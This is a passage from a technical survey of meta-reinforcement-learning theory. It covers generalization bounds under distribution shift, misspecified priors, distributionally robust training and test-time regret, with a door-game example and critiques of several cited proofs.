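For the cluster centres, the incoherence bound is within a factor of five of the measured gap and far better than the alternative. On Omniglot, it more than doubles between 200 and 1,800 updates, while the measured gap hardly changes. The bound is a sum over updates, so it can only grow, whether or not the learned rule becomes more dependent on its tasks. With a single adaptation example per character, the bound reaches 1.03 while the measured gap is 0.033, and incoherence is no better than gradient size.

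The Omniglot numbers also depend on a generous count of tasks. The experiment counts every choice of five characters from 1,200 as a training task, which gives about 20 trillion. These tasks share characters, so they are far from independent, and dividing by their number makes the bound smaller than the theory justifies. A designer who built door games by recombining a few dozen rooms would also have to decide what to count as $n$.

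## When the new tasks come from a different distribution

The bounds in the last two sections assume that new tasks come from the training distribution $p$. If they come from a different target distribution $q$, the gap has a second part, $J_p(\theta) - J_q(\theta)$. More training tasks cannot reduce this part, so a bound has to include some measure of how far apart $p$ and $q$ are.

### A divergence that more tasks do not shrink

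Liu uses the KL divergence. With shift, Theorem 3 reads

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_n(\theta) - J_q(\theta)\right] \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\theta,\phi_{1:n};M_{1:n}) + 2\,D(P_{M_{1:n}}\,\|\,Q_{M_{1:n}})}{n}}.$$

Here $P_{M_{1:n}}$ is the distribution of a whole sample of $n$ training tasks, and $Q_{M_{1:n}}$ is the distribution of $n$ tasks from the target. The tasks are independent, so their divergences add up to $n\,D(p\,\|\,q)$. The $n$ cancels, leaving $\sqrt{2D(p\,\|\,q)}/(1-\gamma)$ for any sample size.

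The derivation in the previous section gives a tighter version. In its first step, pair the learned $\theta$ with fresh tasks from $q$ instead of $p$. The divergence between the real pairing and the fresh one is then $I(\theta;M_{1:n}) + n\,D(p\,\|\,q)$, and the other steps are unchanged. For returns between 0 and $B$,

$$\left|\mathbb{E}\left[J_n(\theta) - J_q(\theta)\right]\right| \le B\sqrt{\frac{I(\theta;M_{1:n})}{2n} + \frac{D(p\,\|\,q)}{2}}.$$

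Suppose training uses only doors 1 to 5, the target distribution includes all ten, and the agent gets ten openings. The divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is $\ln 2$. The rule that tries only the doors that had prizes in training is determined by one of at most $2^5$ sets of doors, so it contains at most $5\ln 2$ nats of information about the training sample.

| Training tasks | True gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|
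| 5 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The bound is close to the actual gap for this rule. But the 0.59 depends only on the two distributions, so it also applies to the elimination rule, whose gap is zero.

### The easier transfer has the infinite bound

If we swap the distributions, the agent trains on all ten doors and afterwards meets only doors 1 to 5. This transfer is easier, even though $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is now infinite, as the background section showed. With ten openings, an agent that finds the prize behind every door in training will also find it behind any of the first five.

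Bounding the two parts of the gap separately avoids the infinity. Mutual information limits the first part, and the total variation between $p$ and $q$ limits the second:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}\left[J_n(\theta) - J_q(\theta)\right]\right| \le B\sqrt{\frac{I(\theta;M_{1:n})}{2n}} + B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

For the doors, the last term is 0.5 in both directions. It is finite, but it is still the same for the easy transfer and the hard one.

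We can distinguish them by comparing how likely each task is under the two distributions. Suppose that no task is more than $c$ times as likely in the target distribution as in training. The agent never earns more in a task than an optimal agent that is told the task, so its shortfall is never negative. Its average shortfall on the target is therefore at most $c$ times its average shortfall in training. If training uses ten doors and the target uses five of them, $c = 2$, so an agent that falls short by an average of 0.02 across the ten doors falls short by at most 0.04 across the five. If training uses five doors and the target uses ten, $c$ is infinite, which is appropriate because training gives no evidence about doors 6 to 10.

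Even in the easy direction, a rule can fail on the target if it has too few openings. With only five, every rule that tries five different doors earns 0.5 in training, including the rule that tries doors 6 to 10. On the target, that rule earns nothing, while a search of doors 1 to 5 would earn 1. This is consistent with the inequality, under which a training shortfall of 0.5 may double to 1 on the target.

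### Splitting the shift into starts, transitions and rewards

Liu's Lemma 4 aims to show which part of the environment is responsible for the divergence. With $H$ steps per episode, it states that

$$D(P_M\,\|\,Q_M) \le D(\rho\,\|\,\rho') + H\max_{s,a}\Big[D\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T'(\cdot\mid s,a)\big) + D\big(r(s,a)\,\|\,r'(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The terms on the right compare initial states, transitions and rewards. If only the rewards change, the other two terms are zero.

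However, the left side compares two distributions over MDPs, while the right side compares two single MDPs. The inequality fails in a small example. Every training task gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 at each of ten steps, whatever the agent does. Every target task does the same with probability 0.6. Each distribution contains a single MDP, and the two MDPs differ, so the left side is infinite. The right side is only 0.204, because the rewards contribute 0.0204 at each step.

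The mistake is in the first line of the proof, in appendix D.2. That line replaces the divergence between the MDPs with the divergence between the trajectories that a policy produces in them, on the assumption that the second is at least as large. But a trajectory gives only partial information about its MDP, so the divergence between trajectories cannot be larger. For example, ten rewards are weak evidence about whether the probability is 0.5 or 0.6, while a full description of the MDP includes the exact probability.

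The remaining steps of the proof are valid for trajectories. For two MDPs and one fixed policy,

$$D(P_\tau\,\|\,Q_\tau) \le D(\rho\,\|\,\rho') + H\max_{s,a}\Big[D\big(T\,\|\,T'\big) + D\big(r\,\|\,r'\big)\Big],$$

and by Pinsker's inequality the expected return changes by at most $B\sqrt{D(P_\tau\,\|\,Q_\tau)/2}$. In the example, the expected return rises from 5 to 6, a change of 1.0. The bound is $10\sqrt{0.204/2} \approx 3.2$. Most of the excess comes from allowing for a return that jumps between 0 and 10 in one go. The ten rewards are independent, so their sum varies much less than that, and the same argument with the smaller spread gives 1.01.

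The condition of one fixed policy still allows adaptation, because once training has fixed $\theta$, the whole adaptation rule is a single history-dependent policy, even though it produces a different $\phi$ in each task. Over $K$ episodes, the whole right side is multiplied by $K$, because each episode has its own initial state and $H$ steps. The result also extends to distributions of tasks if every training task has a slightly altered counterpart that is equally likely in the target distribution, because the overall divergence is then at most the average over the pairs. This applies to a robot that trains in many simulated kitchens, all with slightly wrong friction. It doesn't help in the doors example, because moving the prize from door 4 to door 7 makes the reward term infinite.

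Neither KL divergence nor total variation takes account of how similar two tasks are. In the example, the total variation between the task distributions is 1, its largest possible value, and it would still be 1 if the reward probability changed to 0.9 or to 0.501. The Wasserstein distance does measure similarity. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, which is 0.1 here. If a rule's return changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between tasks, its expected return changes by at most

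$$\left|J_p(\theta) - J_q(\theta)\right| \le L\cdot W(p,q).$$

In the example $L = 10$, so the bound is 1.0, which is exact. Liu mentions Wasserstein bounds for supervised meta-learning but leaves them to future work. Such a bound is hard to use because $L$ depends on the learned rule. A network may respond smoothly to small changes among the training tasks but still fail on tasks just outside them.

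### The same task in training and held out

Liu addresses the problem of infinite divergence with a second bound, for agents that train on a broad set of tasks and later encounter only some of them. The bound adapts the technique of drawing twice as many tasks as training needs. The tasks are drawn in $n$ pairs, and a coin flip $U_i$ decides which task in pair $i$ is used for training and which is held out.

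Now fix one target task $M^*$. For each pair, take the agent's return on $M^*$ if $M^*$ is the training member, and subtract its return on $M^*$ if $M^*$ is the held-out member. Average over the coins, add up the pairs and divide by $n^*$, the number of copies of $M^*$. The average of the result over all target tasks is the subtask error, and Theorem 5 states that

$$\text{subtask error} \le \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n^*}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\sqrt{2\,I(f_i;U_i\mid \text{all pairs})}}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

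Here $f_i$ is the difference between the returns on the two members of pair $i$, counting a member only if it is a copy of $M^*$.

Suppose there is one pair of tasks, with prizes behind doors 4 and 7, and the agent may open one door. A fair coin decides which task is used for training and which is held out, and the agent learns to always open the door that had the prize in training. Let the target be the task with the prize behind door 4. If the agent trained on this task, it earns 1. Otherwise it opens door 7 and earns 0. The subtask error is 0.5. The return is enough to tell how the coin landed, so the information is $\ln 2$. With a highest return of 1 in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the bound is 1.18.

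This error measures whether adding a copy of the target task to training makes the agent better at that task. An agent can therefore have zero error and still perform badly. For example, a rule that always opens door 1 earns nothing on the target with or without the copy, so its subtask error is zero. The definition also requires exact copies. If goals can lie anywhere on an arc, the probability that a particular goal appears in training is zero, and so is $n^*$.

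If neither member of a pair is a copy of $M^*$, the pair adds nothing to the sum, because $f_i$ is zero whichever way the coin falls and so carries no information about the coin. Liu concludes from the formula that adding training tasks unrelated to the target may make the bound worse, since the sum runs over more pairs while $n^*$ stays the same. But adding pairs of this kind leaves the sum unchanged.

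Unrelated tasks can still affect the bound through $\theta$, and the effect may be the opposite of the one Liu describes. Suppose training makes the agent open whichever door most often hid the prize, and the designer adds a thousand pairs with the prize always behind door 8. The agent now always opens door 8, so its average return on the target task falls from 0.5 to 0. Because that return no longer depends on the coin, the bound improves from 1.18 to 0 even though the agent performs worse.

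The earlier factor $c$ does capture this kind of dilution. If the target tasks make up 1% of the training distribution, and their relative proportions are the same in training as in the target, then $c = 100$. Guaranteeing an average shortfall of at most 0.1 on the target requires an average shortfall of at most 0.001 in training.

### The cost of a wrong prior

An agent that keeps a belief has to start from a prior, and training on the wrong distribution gives it the wrong one. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound the resulting loss for posterior sampling. In their version, the agent draws a new guess at the task before every action, instead of once per episode as PEARL does. It may also draw $k$ guesses and choose an action on the basis of all of them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation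 between the true prior and the one the agent uses. If expected rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{loss} \le 2kH^2\varepsilon.$$

The loss is relative to the same algorithm with the correct prior. The proof has three steps:

1. *From actions to histories.* Run the algorithm once with each prior. The total variation between the two resulting histories is at most the sum, over the $H$ steps, of the average total variation between the action probabilities after the same history.
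2. *From beliefs to actions.* An action that depends only on $k$ draws from the belief changes its probabilities by at most $k$ times the total variation between the beliefs.
3. *From priors to beliefs.* Averaged over histories, the beliefs differ by at most $2\varepsilon$.

The histories therefore differ with probability at most $2kH\varepsilon$, and a different history can cost at most $H$.

The third step is the least obvious, because one surprising observation can turn a small difference between priors into a large difference between beliefs. Suppose the agent's prior leaves out door 10 and gives each of the other nine doors probability 1/9, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$. After $h$ empty doors, the true belief is uniform over $10-h$ doors and the agent's is uniform over $9-h$, so the total variation distance between them is $1/(10-h)$. After nine empty doors the two beliefs disagree completely,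 but the search lasts that long only if the prize is behind door 10, which has probability 0.1. The probability of still searching after $h$ doors is $(10-h)/10$, so the average difference is 0.1 at every stage, within the limit of 0.2.

In this game the agent loses 0.1, since it fails only when the prize is behind door 10. The bound doesn't help, because the total reward is at most 1 and the limit on the probability of a different history is $2 \times 10 \times 0.1 = 2$, which is more than any probability can be. The earlier result for a Bayes-optimal policy planned with the wrong distribution, $2B\cdot\mathrm{TV}$, gives 0.2. It applies because, in this game, posterior sampling with a new draw at each step is the same as elimination.

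In general the two results differ by a factor of $H$, which is unavoidable for posterior sampling. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this with a set of slot-machine arms. One of many ordinary arms pays nearly 1, and the others pay almost nothing. There is also a special arm, which with probability $\varepsilon$ is the best arm and pays 1. Otherwise it pays very little, but the exact amount identifies the good ordinary arm.

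With the correct prior, posterior sampling tries the special arm with probability about $\varepsilon$ at each step, because that is how often it samples a task in which this arm is best. After trying it once, the algorithm can identify the good arm and earns nearly 1 at every later step. With a prior that gives the special arm no chance of being best, the algorithm never tries it. The missed rewards add up to a loss of about $k\varepsilon H^2/2$, a quarter of the upper bound. For $H = 100$, $k = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the loss is about 0.5.

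But with enough ordinary arms, posterior sampling earns only about 0.5 out of a possible 100, even when its prior is correct. A Bayes-optimal agent would try the special arm first under both priors, because of the information it gives, and would then earn close to 99. The quadratic loss arises because posterior sampling explores only by chance.

An experiment in the same paper shows a similar weakness. It has 20 arms, ten steps and 16 possible tasks, four of which together have 90% of the probability. Four of the arms quickly reveal the task but always give little reward. Posterior sampling never chose them for information, even with the correct prior, because none of them is the best arm in any task. An algorithm called knowledge gradient, which values an action by how much it would improve the next decision, tried them first. With the correct prior, it got much more reward than any version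 of posterior sampling. The misspecified agents used a uniform prior, for which $\varepsilon = 0.65$ and the theorem's bound is 13 times the largest possible loss.

The paper also studies agents that estimate the prior from earlier episodes. In a problem with six arms in two correlated groups, the performance of an agent that learned only the average reward of each arm levelled off well below that of an agent with the true prior. An agent that also learned the correlations performed almost as well as the one with the true prior after 5,000 episodes of exploration.

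The theorem also holds for MDPs with hidden states. Liu objects that total variation between priors doesn't show whether the environment's initial states, transitions or rewards have changed. That is true of this bound, but it is no reason to prefer KL divergence, because one can also split the total variation between trajectories into parts, using the inequality in step 1, which holds for transitions and rewards as well as actions.

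### Training for the worst plausible distribution

The results so far take the learned rule as given. A designer who expects a shift can also change the training. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, train against the worst distribution within some distance $R$ of the training distribution:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q\,:\,D(p\,\|\,q)\le R}\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim q}\left[V_M - J(\theta,M)\right],$$

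where $V_M$ is the return of an agent told the task. The divergence has the same order as in Liu's theorem. For training on doors 1 to 5, a radius of $\ln 2$ is enough to include the uniform distribution over all ten doors.

In practice the designer has only a sample of tasks. The simplest method gives each training task a weight and lets an adversary choose the weights. Training cycles through improving the rule on the weighted tasks, moving weight towards tasks with low return, and adjusting a penalty that keeps the weights within the allowed distance.

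For example, an agent may have two doors and be able to open only one. In training, the prize is behind door 4 in 90% of tasks and behind door 7 in the rest, so the ordinary solution is always to open door 4. For a radius below 0.37, the adversary cannot give door 7 more than half the weight, and the robust solution is the same. Above 0.37 it can, and the robust solution is to choose a door by tossing a coin. The agent then earns 0.5 on average under any weights, but its return on the training distribution falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A badly chosen radius therefore either gives no protection or gives up much of the return to protect against a shift that never happens.

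Reweighting is limited in two ways. First, a door that never had the prize in training has weight zero, and reweighting cannot change that. Second, the algorithm moves weight towards tasks with low returns, although the objective uses the shortfall $V_M - J(\theta,M)$. If one training task had no prize, its shortfall would always be zero but its return would be the lowest, so the adversary would shift weight towards a task from which the agent can learn nothing.

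To generate tasks outside the sample, Ajay and colleagues train a network that maps a short vector $z$ to a task's rewards or transitions. The adversary then shifts the distribution of $z$ instead of the weights, and the agent trains on the resulting imagined tasks. Their method, DiAMetR, avoids choosing a single radius by training several rules, each with a larger radius than the last. After training, it treats the choice among them as a bandit problem, trying the rules on tasks from the target distribution and increasingly choosing the one that earns the most reward.

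A theorem motivates this for a simplified problem in which the agent explores with a fixed random policy until an episode ends at the goal, and then keeps returning there. The regret for a goal is the expected number of episodes needed to find it. In the doors example, with one opening per episode, suppose the prize is behind one of doors 1 to 5 in 99% of training tasks and behind one of doors 6 to 10 in the other 1%, split evenly within each group. The best random policy for training opens each common door 18.2% of the time and each rare door 1.8%. It needs 5.5 episodes on average to find a prize behind a common door and 55 for a rare one. If all ten doors then become equally likely, the average is 30 episodes, compared with 10 for a policy that opens all doors equally often.

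If the rare doors never appear in training, this explorer never opens them, and its regret is infinite. This is partly because the model gives the explorer no memory and no way to change its habits. An agent that ruled out empty doors would have only the other five left to try after five misses. The theorem also shows that the penalty for a badly chosen radius grows roughly with the square root of the ratio between the chosen radius and the right one. This favours using a series of closely spaced radii over a single guess.

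In 2022 Ajay and colleagues tested the method, DiAMetR, on four simulated problems, in which a four-legged robot looked for a goal, an agent steered through wind, and robot arms located or pushed an object. They compared it with RL², VariBAD and HyperX, an exploration-focused relative of VariBAD, using four training runs each. DiAMetR matched or beat all three on every target distribution. Its performance fell as the shift grew, but more slowly than theirs, so its advantage widened. Always using the rule with the largest radius hurt performance when the shift was small.

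DiAMetR needed 250 trials on the target distribution to choose its rule, each consisting of several episodes in one task. The comparison is fair because the other methods had the same 250 trials for fine-tuning. But it applies to an agent that can practise on many tasks of the new kind, such as a robot chef that can try many unfamiliar kitchens. An agent that has to perform well in the first kitchen would not have time to choose a radius this way.

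### Virtual tasks between and beyond the real ones

Imagined tasks also serve as preparation for shift without an adversary. An earlier method, LDM, adds tasks to VariBAD by taking weighted averages of the vectors that describe the training tasks, and imagines only their rewards. TAVT, the method of Kim and colleagues, adds the mismatch penalty described earlier and also makes distances between descriptions meaningful. It measures the distance between tasks $i$ and $j$ by

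$$d(M_i,M_j) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\left|r_i(s,a)-r_j(s,a)\right| + \eta\,W\big(T_i(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T_j(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ sets the importance of transitions relative to rewards. The encoder learns to place the descriptions of two tasks this far apart. Target speeds, for example, then line up in order.

The weights in an average add up to 1, but some may be negative, so a virtual task can lie outside the range of the training tasks. For example, if the two training speeds are 1 and 3 and the weights are between −0.5 and 1.5, virtual speeds range from 0 to 4. A second network learns to tell real data from generated data, and the generator learns to produce data that the second network classifies as real.

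Imagined transitions caused more trouble than imagined rewards, because errors in the imagined next state made the agent overestimate future rewards. Mixing each imagined next state with a real one from a training task keeps the value estimates stable. However, the best mixture was only 10% imagined, so the agent practises on transitions much closer to those of the training tasks than to those of the virtual task.

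Kim and colleagues tested the method on two Meta-World problems, in which a robot arm must reach a point or push an object to it. In the shifted versions, the test goals lie either inside a region left out of training or outside the region training covered. The table gives average success rates over five training runs. AMAGO is a transformer-based method.

| Problem | New goals | MAML | RL² | VariBAD | LDM | AMAGO | TAVT |
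|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Same region as training | 97% | 95% | 73% | 76% | 71% | 98% |
| Reach | Inside the gap | 56% | 86% | 82% | 87% | 93% | 96% |
| Reach | Outside the region | 48% | 73% | 82% | 79% | 43% | 99% |
| Push | Same region as training | 94% | 98% | 88% | 83% | 87% | 98% |
| Push | Inside the gap | 78% | 79% | 83% | 77% | 98% | 98% |
| Push | Outside the region | 55% | 38% | 65% | 72% | 83% | 92% |

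A method can score well on the training distribution and still do poorly outside it. RL² succeeded as often as TAVT at pushing objects to familiar goals, but in only 38% of cases when the goals lay outside the training region. Inside the gap, TAVT was about level with AMAGO. TAVT's advantage was clearest for reaching goals outside the region. For pushing, its 9-point lead over AMAGO is no larger than the variation between runs.

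Kim and colleagues also tested the same method on walking and running robots. A simulated cheetah trained at target speeds below 0.5 and between 3 and 3.5, then had to run at speeds from 0.75 to 2.75. Its return was close to that of a version also trained on the test speeds. When they removed parts of the method one at a time on two problems, each removal lowered the return, including removal of the virtual tasks.

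In all the shifted tests, the training and target tasks do not overlap. Total variation is therefore 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, so the bounds based on them would not rule out complete failure. The success rates of 92% to 99% depend on the similarity between training and target tasks, since a goal just outside the training region requires nearly the same movements as one just inside it. Only the Wasserstein bound takes this similarity into account.

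The doors have no such structure. Every pair of doors is equally far apart by TAVT's measure, and an average of the tasks for doors 4 and 7 would probably have half a prize behind each. No weighted average of the first five tasks puts a prize behind door 6. To handle that shift, the agent instead needs a rule to keep searching when every familiar door is empty.

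## What adaptation inside a new environment can add

The earlier bounds take the agent's experience in the new task as given. If the agent can play many episodes there, it can also learn from the task itself, and prior training mainly affects how fast it does so. With unlimited practice it could match an agent told which task it faces, so that agent is the yardstick here. In this section, regret is the total shortfall from it over $K$ episodes:

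$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_M - J_k\right),$$

where $V_M$ is the informed agent's expected return per episode and $J_k$ is the learning agent's expected return in episode $k$.

### Why a single attempt may not be enough

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that some problems cannot be solved without practice in the new task. Its hard case is the door game with one opening, where even the Bayes-optimal policy earns only 0.10 on average, however long the training.

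If the prize stays in the same place for $K$ episodes, an agent that rules out empty doors opens 4.5 of them on average and then always succeeds. Its average loss per episode is 0.45 for $K = 10$, 0.1 for $K = 45$ and 0.0045 for $K = 1{,}000$.

### What prior training is worth in the long run

As $K$ grows, prior training may help very little. Ye and colleagues prove that for one class of tasks, even an agent given the exact task distribution cannot, in the limit, reduce its regret by more than a factor of 16 compared with UCB, a standard algorithm that has no information about the distribution. They suspect the true factor is close to 1.

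The tasks in this class are bandits. Each arm has an average reward between 0 and 1, and tasks are drawn from a continuous density that is positive for every combination of averages. Training provides a fixed amount of information, but the precision the agent needs keeps growing with $K$. In some tasks two arms are almost equally good, and knowing a smooth density gives the agent almost no information about which is better, so it has to try both many times.

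The theorem proves only that such a class exists, and the result fails for others. One example is a set of ten noisy doors, where the good door pays 1 with probability 0.75 and each of the others pays 1 with probability 0.25. An agent that knows these rules can keep its total regret below a fixed limit for every $K$, because opening the good door keeps confirming that it is good. An agent that must allow for any average payoffs has to return to poor-looking doors from time to time, so its regret grows like $\ln K$, and the advantage of knowing the rules grows without limit.

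### Collecting policies and eliminating them

Ye and colleagues propose an algorithm for fixed $K$ called policy collection-elimination (PCE). It prepares a short list of policies in training, then tries them one by one in the new task.

1. *Train.* Sample $n$ tasks, learn a near-optimal policy for each, and estimate what every policy earns in every task.
2. *Collect.* A policy covers a task if it earns about as much there as the task's own policy does, and about as much as it earned in the task it was trained on. Keep adding the policy that covers the most uncovered tasks, until the list covers all but a fraction $3/\sqrt{K}$ of the sample. If $n$ is too small for a list of that length, double it and start again.
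3. *Eliminate.* In the new task, play the policy with the highest recorded return. If its average return differs from the record by more than noise could explain, drop it and move to the next.

The order matters because, while a policy that suits the new task is still on the list, the policy the agent is using has a recorded return at least as high as that policy's. If its actual returns match the record, the agent is losing little. If they don't, the agent soon drops it.

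The resulting regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{CK}\,\ln K + C,$$

where $C$ is the smallest number of tasks that together have probability at least $1 - 1/\sqrt{K}$. The tasks left out hardly matter. When the total reward per episode is at most 1, the agent can lose at most $K$ in any of them, and it meets one with probability at most $1/\sqrt{K}$, so they add at most $\sqrt{K}$ to the expected regret.

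Without prior training, the usual bound is of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|HK}$, so prior training replaces the product $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|H$ with $C$. For ten possible kitchens, each with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, the bound becomes 100 times smaller, apart from the logarithm. If the task probabilities fall exponentially, $C$ grows only like $\ln K$, even with infinitely many tasks. No method can do much better for every distribution, because there is a matching lower bound of order $\sqrt{CK}$.

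This is consistent with the long-run result. Under a continuous density, each individual task has probability zero, so no finite set of tasks has the required total probability, and $C$ is infinite.

In the door game with one opening, there is one state in which to choose, ten actions and one step, so $C = |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|H = 10$ and the bound promises no improvement. PCE is also slow there because it allows for noise that the game does not have. It drops a policy after $j$ episodes if the average return is off by at least

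$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{K}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4K^{3/2})}{j}}.$$

For $K = 1{,}000$, it opens each empty door 31 times before ruling it out. Its expected regret is about 140, compared with 4.5 for elimination. Its rule for when $n$ is large enough also requires more than 160,000 training tasks, although a sample of a few dozen usually contains all ten doors.

### Identifying the task, then committing

A stronger assumption gives much lower regret. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that there are $M$ possible tasks and that training has recovered all of them exactly. Any two tasks $i$ and $j$ must also differ by a margin $\lambda$ in at least one state-action pair:

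$$\sum_{s'}\left|T_i(s' \mid s,a) - T_j(s' \mid s,a)\right| \ge \lambda.$$

The agent must be able to reach every state within half an episode on average. Without the margin, regret still grows like $\sqrt{K}$ in the worst case, even with perfect knowledge of the tasks.

The strategy, identify-then-commit, comes from earlier work on transferring robots from simulation to reality. The agent picks two candidate tasks at random, finds the state-action pair where they differ most, and visits it $m$ times. It then drops the candidate under which the observed next states were less likely. After $M - 1$ such tests one candidate is left, and the agent plays that task's optimal policy from then on. The regret is at most of order

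$$\frac{HM^2\ln(MK)\,\ln^2(|\mathcal{S}|MK/\lambda)}{\lambda^4}.$$

One factor of $M$ comes from the number of tests. The other arises because the best route to the revealing state may depend on the task, so the agent tries the route for each remaining candidate in turn. The factor $H$ is the most reward the agent can lose in one episode when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A bandit has no routes to find, so one factor of $M$ disappears. The noisy doors example, with one opening per episode, illustrates how many episodes the tests need. Suppose the good door is either 4 or 7. Door 4 then gives a reward with probability 0.75 in task 4 and 0.25 in task 7. The probabilities of reward and no reward each differ by 0.5 between the tasks, so $\lambda = 1$. The agent opens door 4 $m$ times, then drops task 4 if it received a reward less than half the time and task 7 otherwise. By Hoeffding's inequality,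 a test drops the true task with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$. Setting $m = 8\ln(10K)$ limits this probability to $1/(10K)$, so nine tests keep the risk of a wrong commitment below $1/K$.

| Episodes, $K$ | Openings per test | Openings before committing | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74 | 666 | 67% |
| 100,000 | 111 | 999 | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | 148 | 1,332 | 0.01% |

A wrong opening adds 0.5 to the regret on average, so the regret is at most about 334 for 1,000 episodes and 667 for 10 million. With 1,000 episodes, the agent spends most of its time on identification. If it also had to find its way to each door, the limit on the expected number of episodes spent on tests would rise by a factor of $2M$, from 666 to 13,320.

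For bandits, Mutti and Tamar set $m = 2\ln(2MK)/\lambda^4$, which is only 20 openings for $K = 1{,}000$. This is too few, because a test of 20 openings drops the true task at least 0.4% of the time, about 40 times the error that the proof allows. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as if the log-likelihood ratio of one opening varied by at most 1, but here it varies by $2\ln 3 \approx 2.2$. The fourth power of $\lambda$, however, is more conservative than necessary for doors like these, where $m = 8\ln(MK)/\lambda^2$ is enough.

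### Whether the cost must grow with the number of tasks

Mutti and Tamar also give a lower bound on regret, of order $HM\ln(K)/\lambda$, and conclude that identify-then-commit is nearly optimal. In their hard instance, the agent chooses between two corridors of doors. In the first, one door gives a reward of 1 and the others give only $1/\sqrt{K}$ less, so the agent can hardly tell which is best. The doors in the second corridor reveal the task but give less reward, by at least $\ln(K)/\sqrt{K}$. Staying in the first corridor leads to regret of order $\sqrt{K}$, so the agent does better to identify the task in the second corridor first, despite the lower reward.

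The proof supports a weaker bound than the formula suggests. It holds only for $M - 1 \le K \le C'$, where $C'$ is a constant, and the bound it gives contains the factor $1/(4(\sqrt{C'} - \ln C'))$. More tasks require more episodes, and raising $C'$ to allow them makes this factor smaller. With about as many episodes as tasks, the bound grows like $\sqrt{M}\ln M$ rather than in proportion to $M$. The factor $H$ is also doubtful, because the proof counts the time needed for identification in steps but multiplies it by a loss per episode, and the total reward in an episode of this instance is at most 1.

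The original door game still shows a linear dependence on $M$. In that game $\lambda = 2$, the largest possible value, and with $M$ doors no agent can open fewer than $(M-1)/2$ empty ones on average. This lower bound does not grow with $K$. Logarithmic growth in $K$ arises when an agent commits to the wrong policy and cannot notice, because the policy produces the same observations as it would in the task the agent believes it is in. The agent must then reduce the risk of error to about $1/K$ before it commits.

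Some sets of tasks are easier to tell apart. Mutti and Tamar give three conditions, each of which replaces the factor $M^2$ in the upper bound:

| Condition | Factor | Example with 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Any two tasks differ somewhere | $M^2$ | 10,000 |
| Tasks form $G$ clusters of at most $N$ tasks, and one state-action pair tells each cluster from the rest | $G^2 + N^2$ | 425 for 5 clusters of 20 |
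| One easily reached state-action pair splits any set of candidates, leaving at most a fraction $\beta$ on either side | $\log_{1/\beta} M$ | 9 for $\beta = 0.6$ |
| A few policies, $I$ in number, visit all the revealing pairs | $I$ | 2 for two policies |

Their example of a revealing policy is lighting a torch before crossing dark terrain. The door problem has no such shortcut, because opening a door only distinguishes one task from all the others.

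Mutti, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *A Classification View on Meta Learning Bandits*, replace these conditions with one number for bandits. Take any set $S$ of remaining candidates, choose the best test for it, and assume the true task is the one for which that test rules out the fewest others. The classification coefficient is the largest value, over all sets $S$, of

$$\frac{\text{number of candidates in } S}{\text{number that the test rules out}}.$$

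The coefficient is 2 if some test always rules out half of the candidates, and 10 for the ten doors, because an empty door rules out only one task. The regret is at most of order $C_\lambda \ln^2(MK)/\lambda^2$, where $C_\lambda$ is this coefficient and $\lambda$ now measures separation by the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a family of hard bandits and large enough $K$, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below order $\tilde C_\lambda/\lambda^2$ with probability above $1 - 1/K$, where $\tilde C_\lambda$ is the coefficient when the agent may choose its tests at random. This lower bound is firmer evidence that regret can grow with the number of tasks.

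In simulations, a decision tree built from such tests identified one of 40 tasks with 40 arms in fewer than 1,000 pulls on average. On bandits whose informative arms are never the best ones, it committed earlier than posterior sampling but lost more reward while testing. An optimistic algorithm kept pulling nearly optimal arms that gave little information, and its regret kept growing.

The tree tolerates small errors in the estimated tasks, but neither method can handle a task that is missing from the list. If training on the noisy doors never included door 9, an agent that encountered it would settle on one of the other nine doors and lose 0.5 in every later episode.

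### Gradient adaptation and each task's own optimum

Gradient adaptation does not need a list of tasks. Most theory for MAML compares the learned starting point with the best possible starting point, which may still adapt poorly. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation* (Xu and Zhu, 2024) instead bounds how far the adapted policy falls short of each task's optimum, on average.

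Their agent collects data once with its starting policy $\pi_\theta$ and estimates $Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ and then following $\pi_\theta$. It reuses these data for many optimisation steps, where MAML takes one gradient step, and solves

$$\phi = \arg\max_{\phi'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\right] - c\,D^2(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\phi'}),$$

with states drawn from the data and actions from $\pi_{\phi'}$. The second term, with weight $c$, penalises distance from the starting policy. A single policy-gradient step is a special case.

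For a policy stored as a table, the average shortfall after one adaptation is at most

$$\text{training error} + \frac{2(1+\gamma)A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\nu_{\min}}\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

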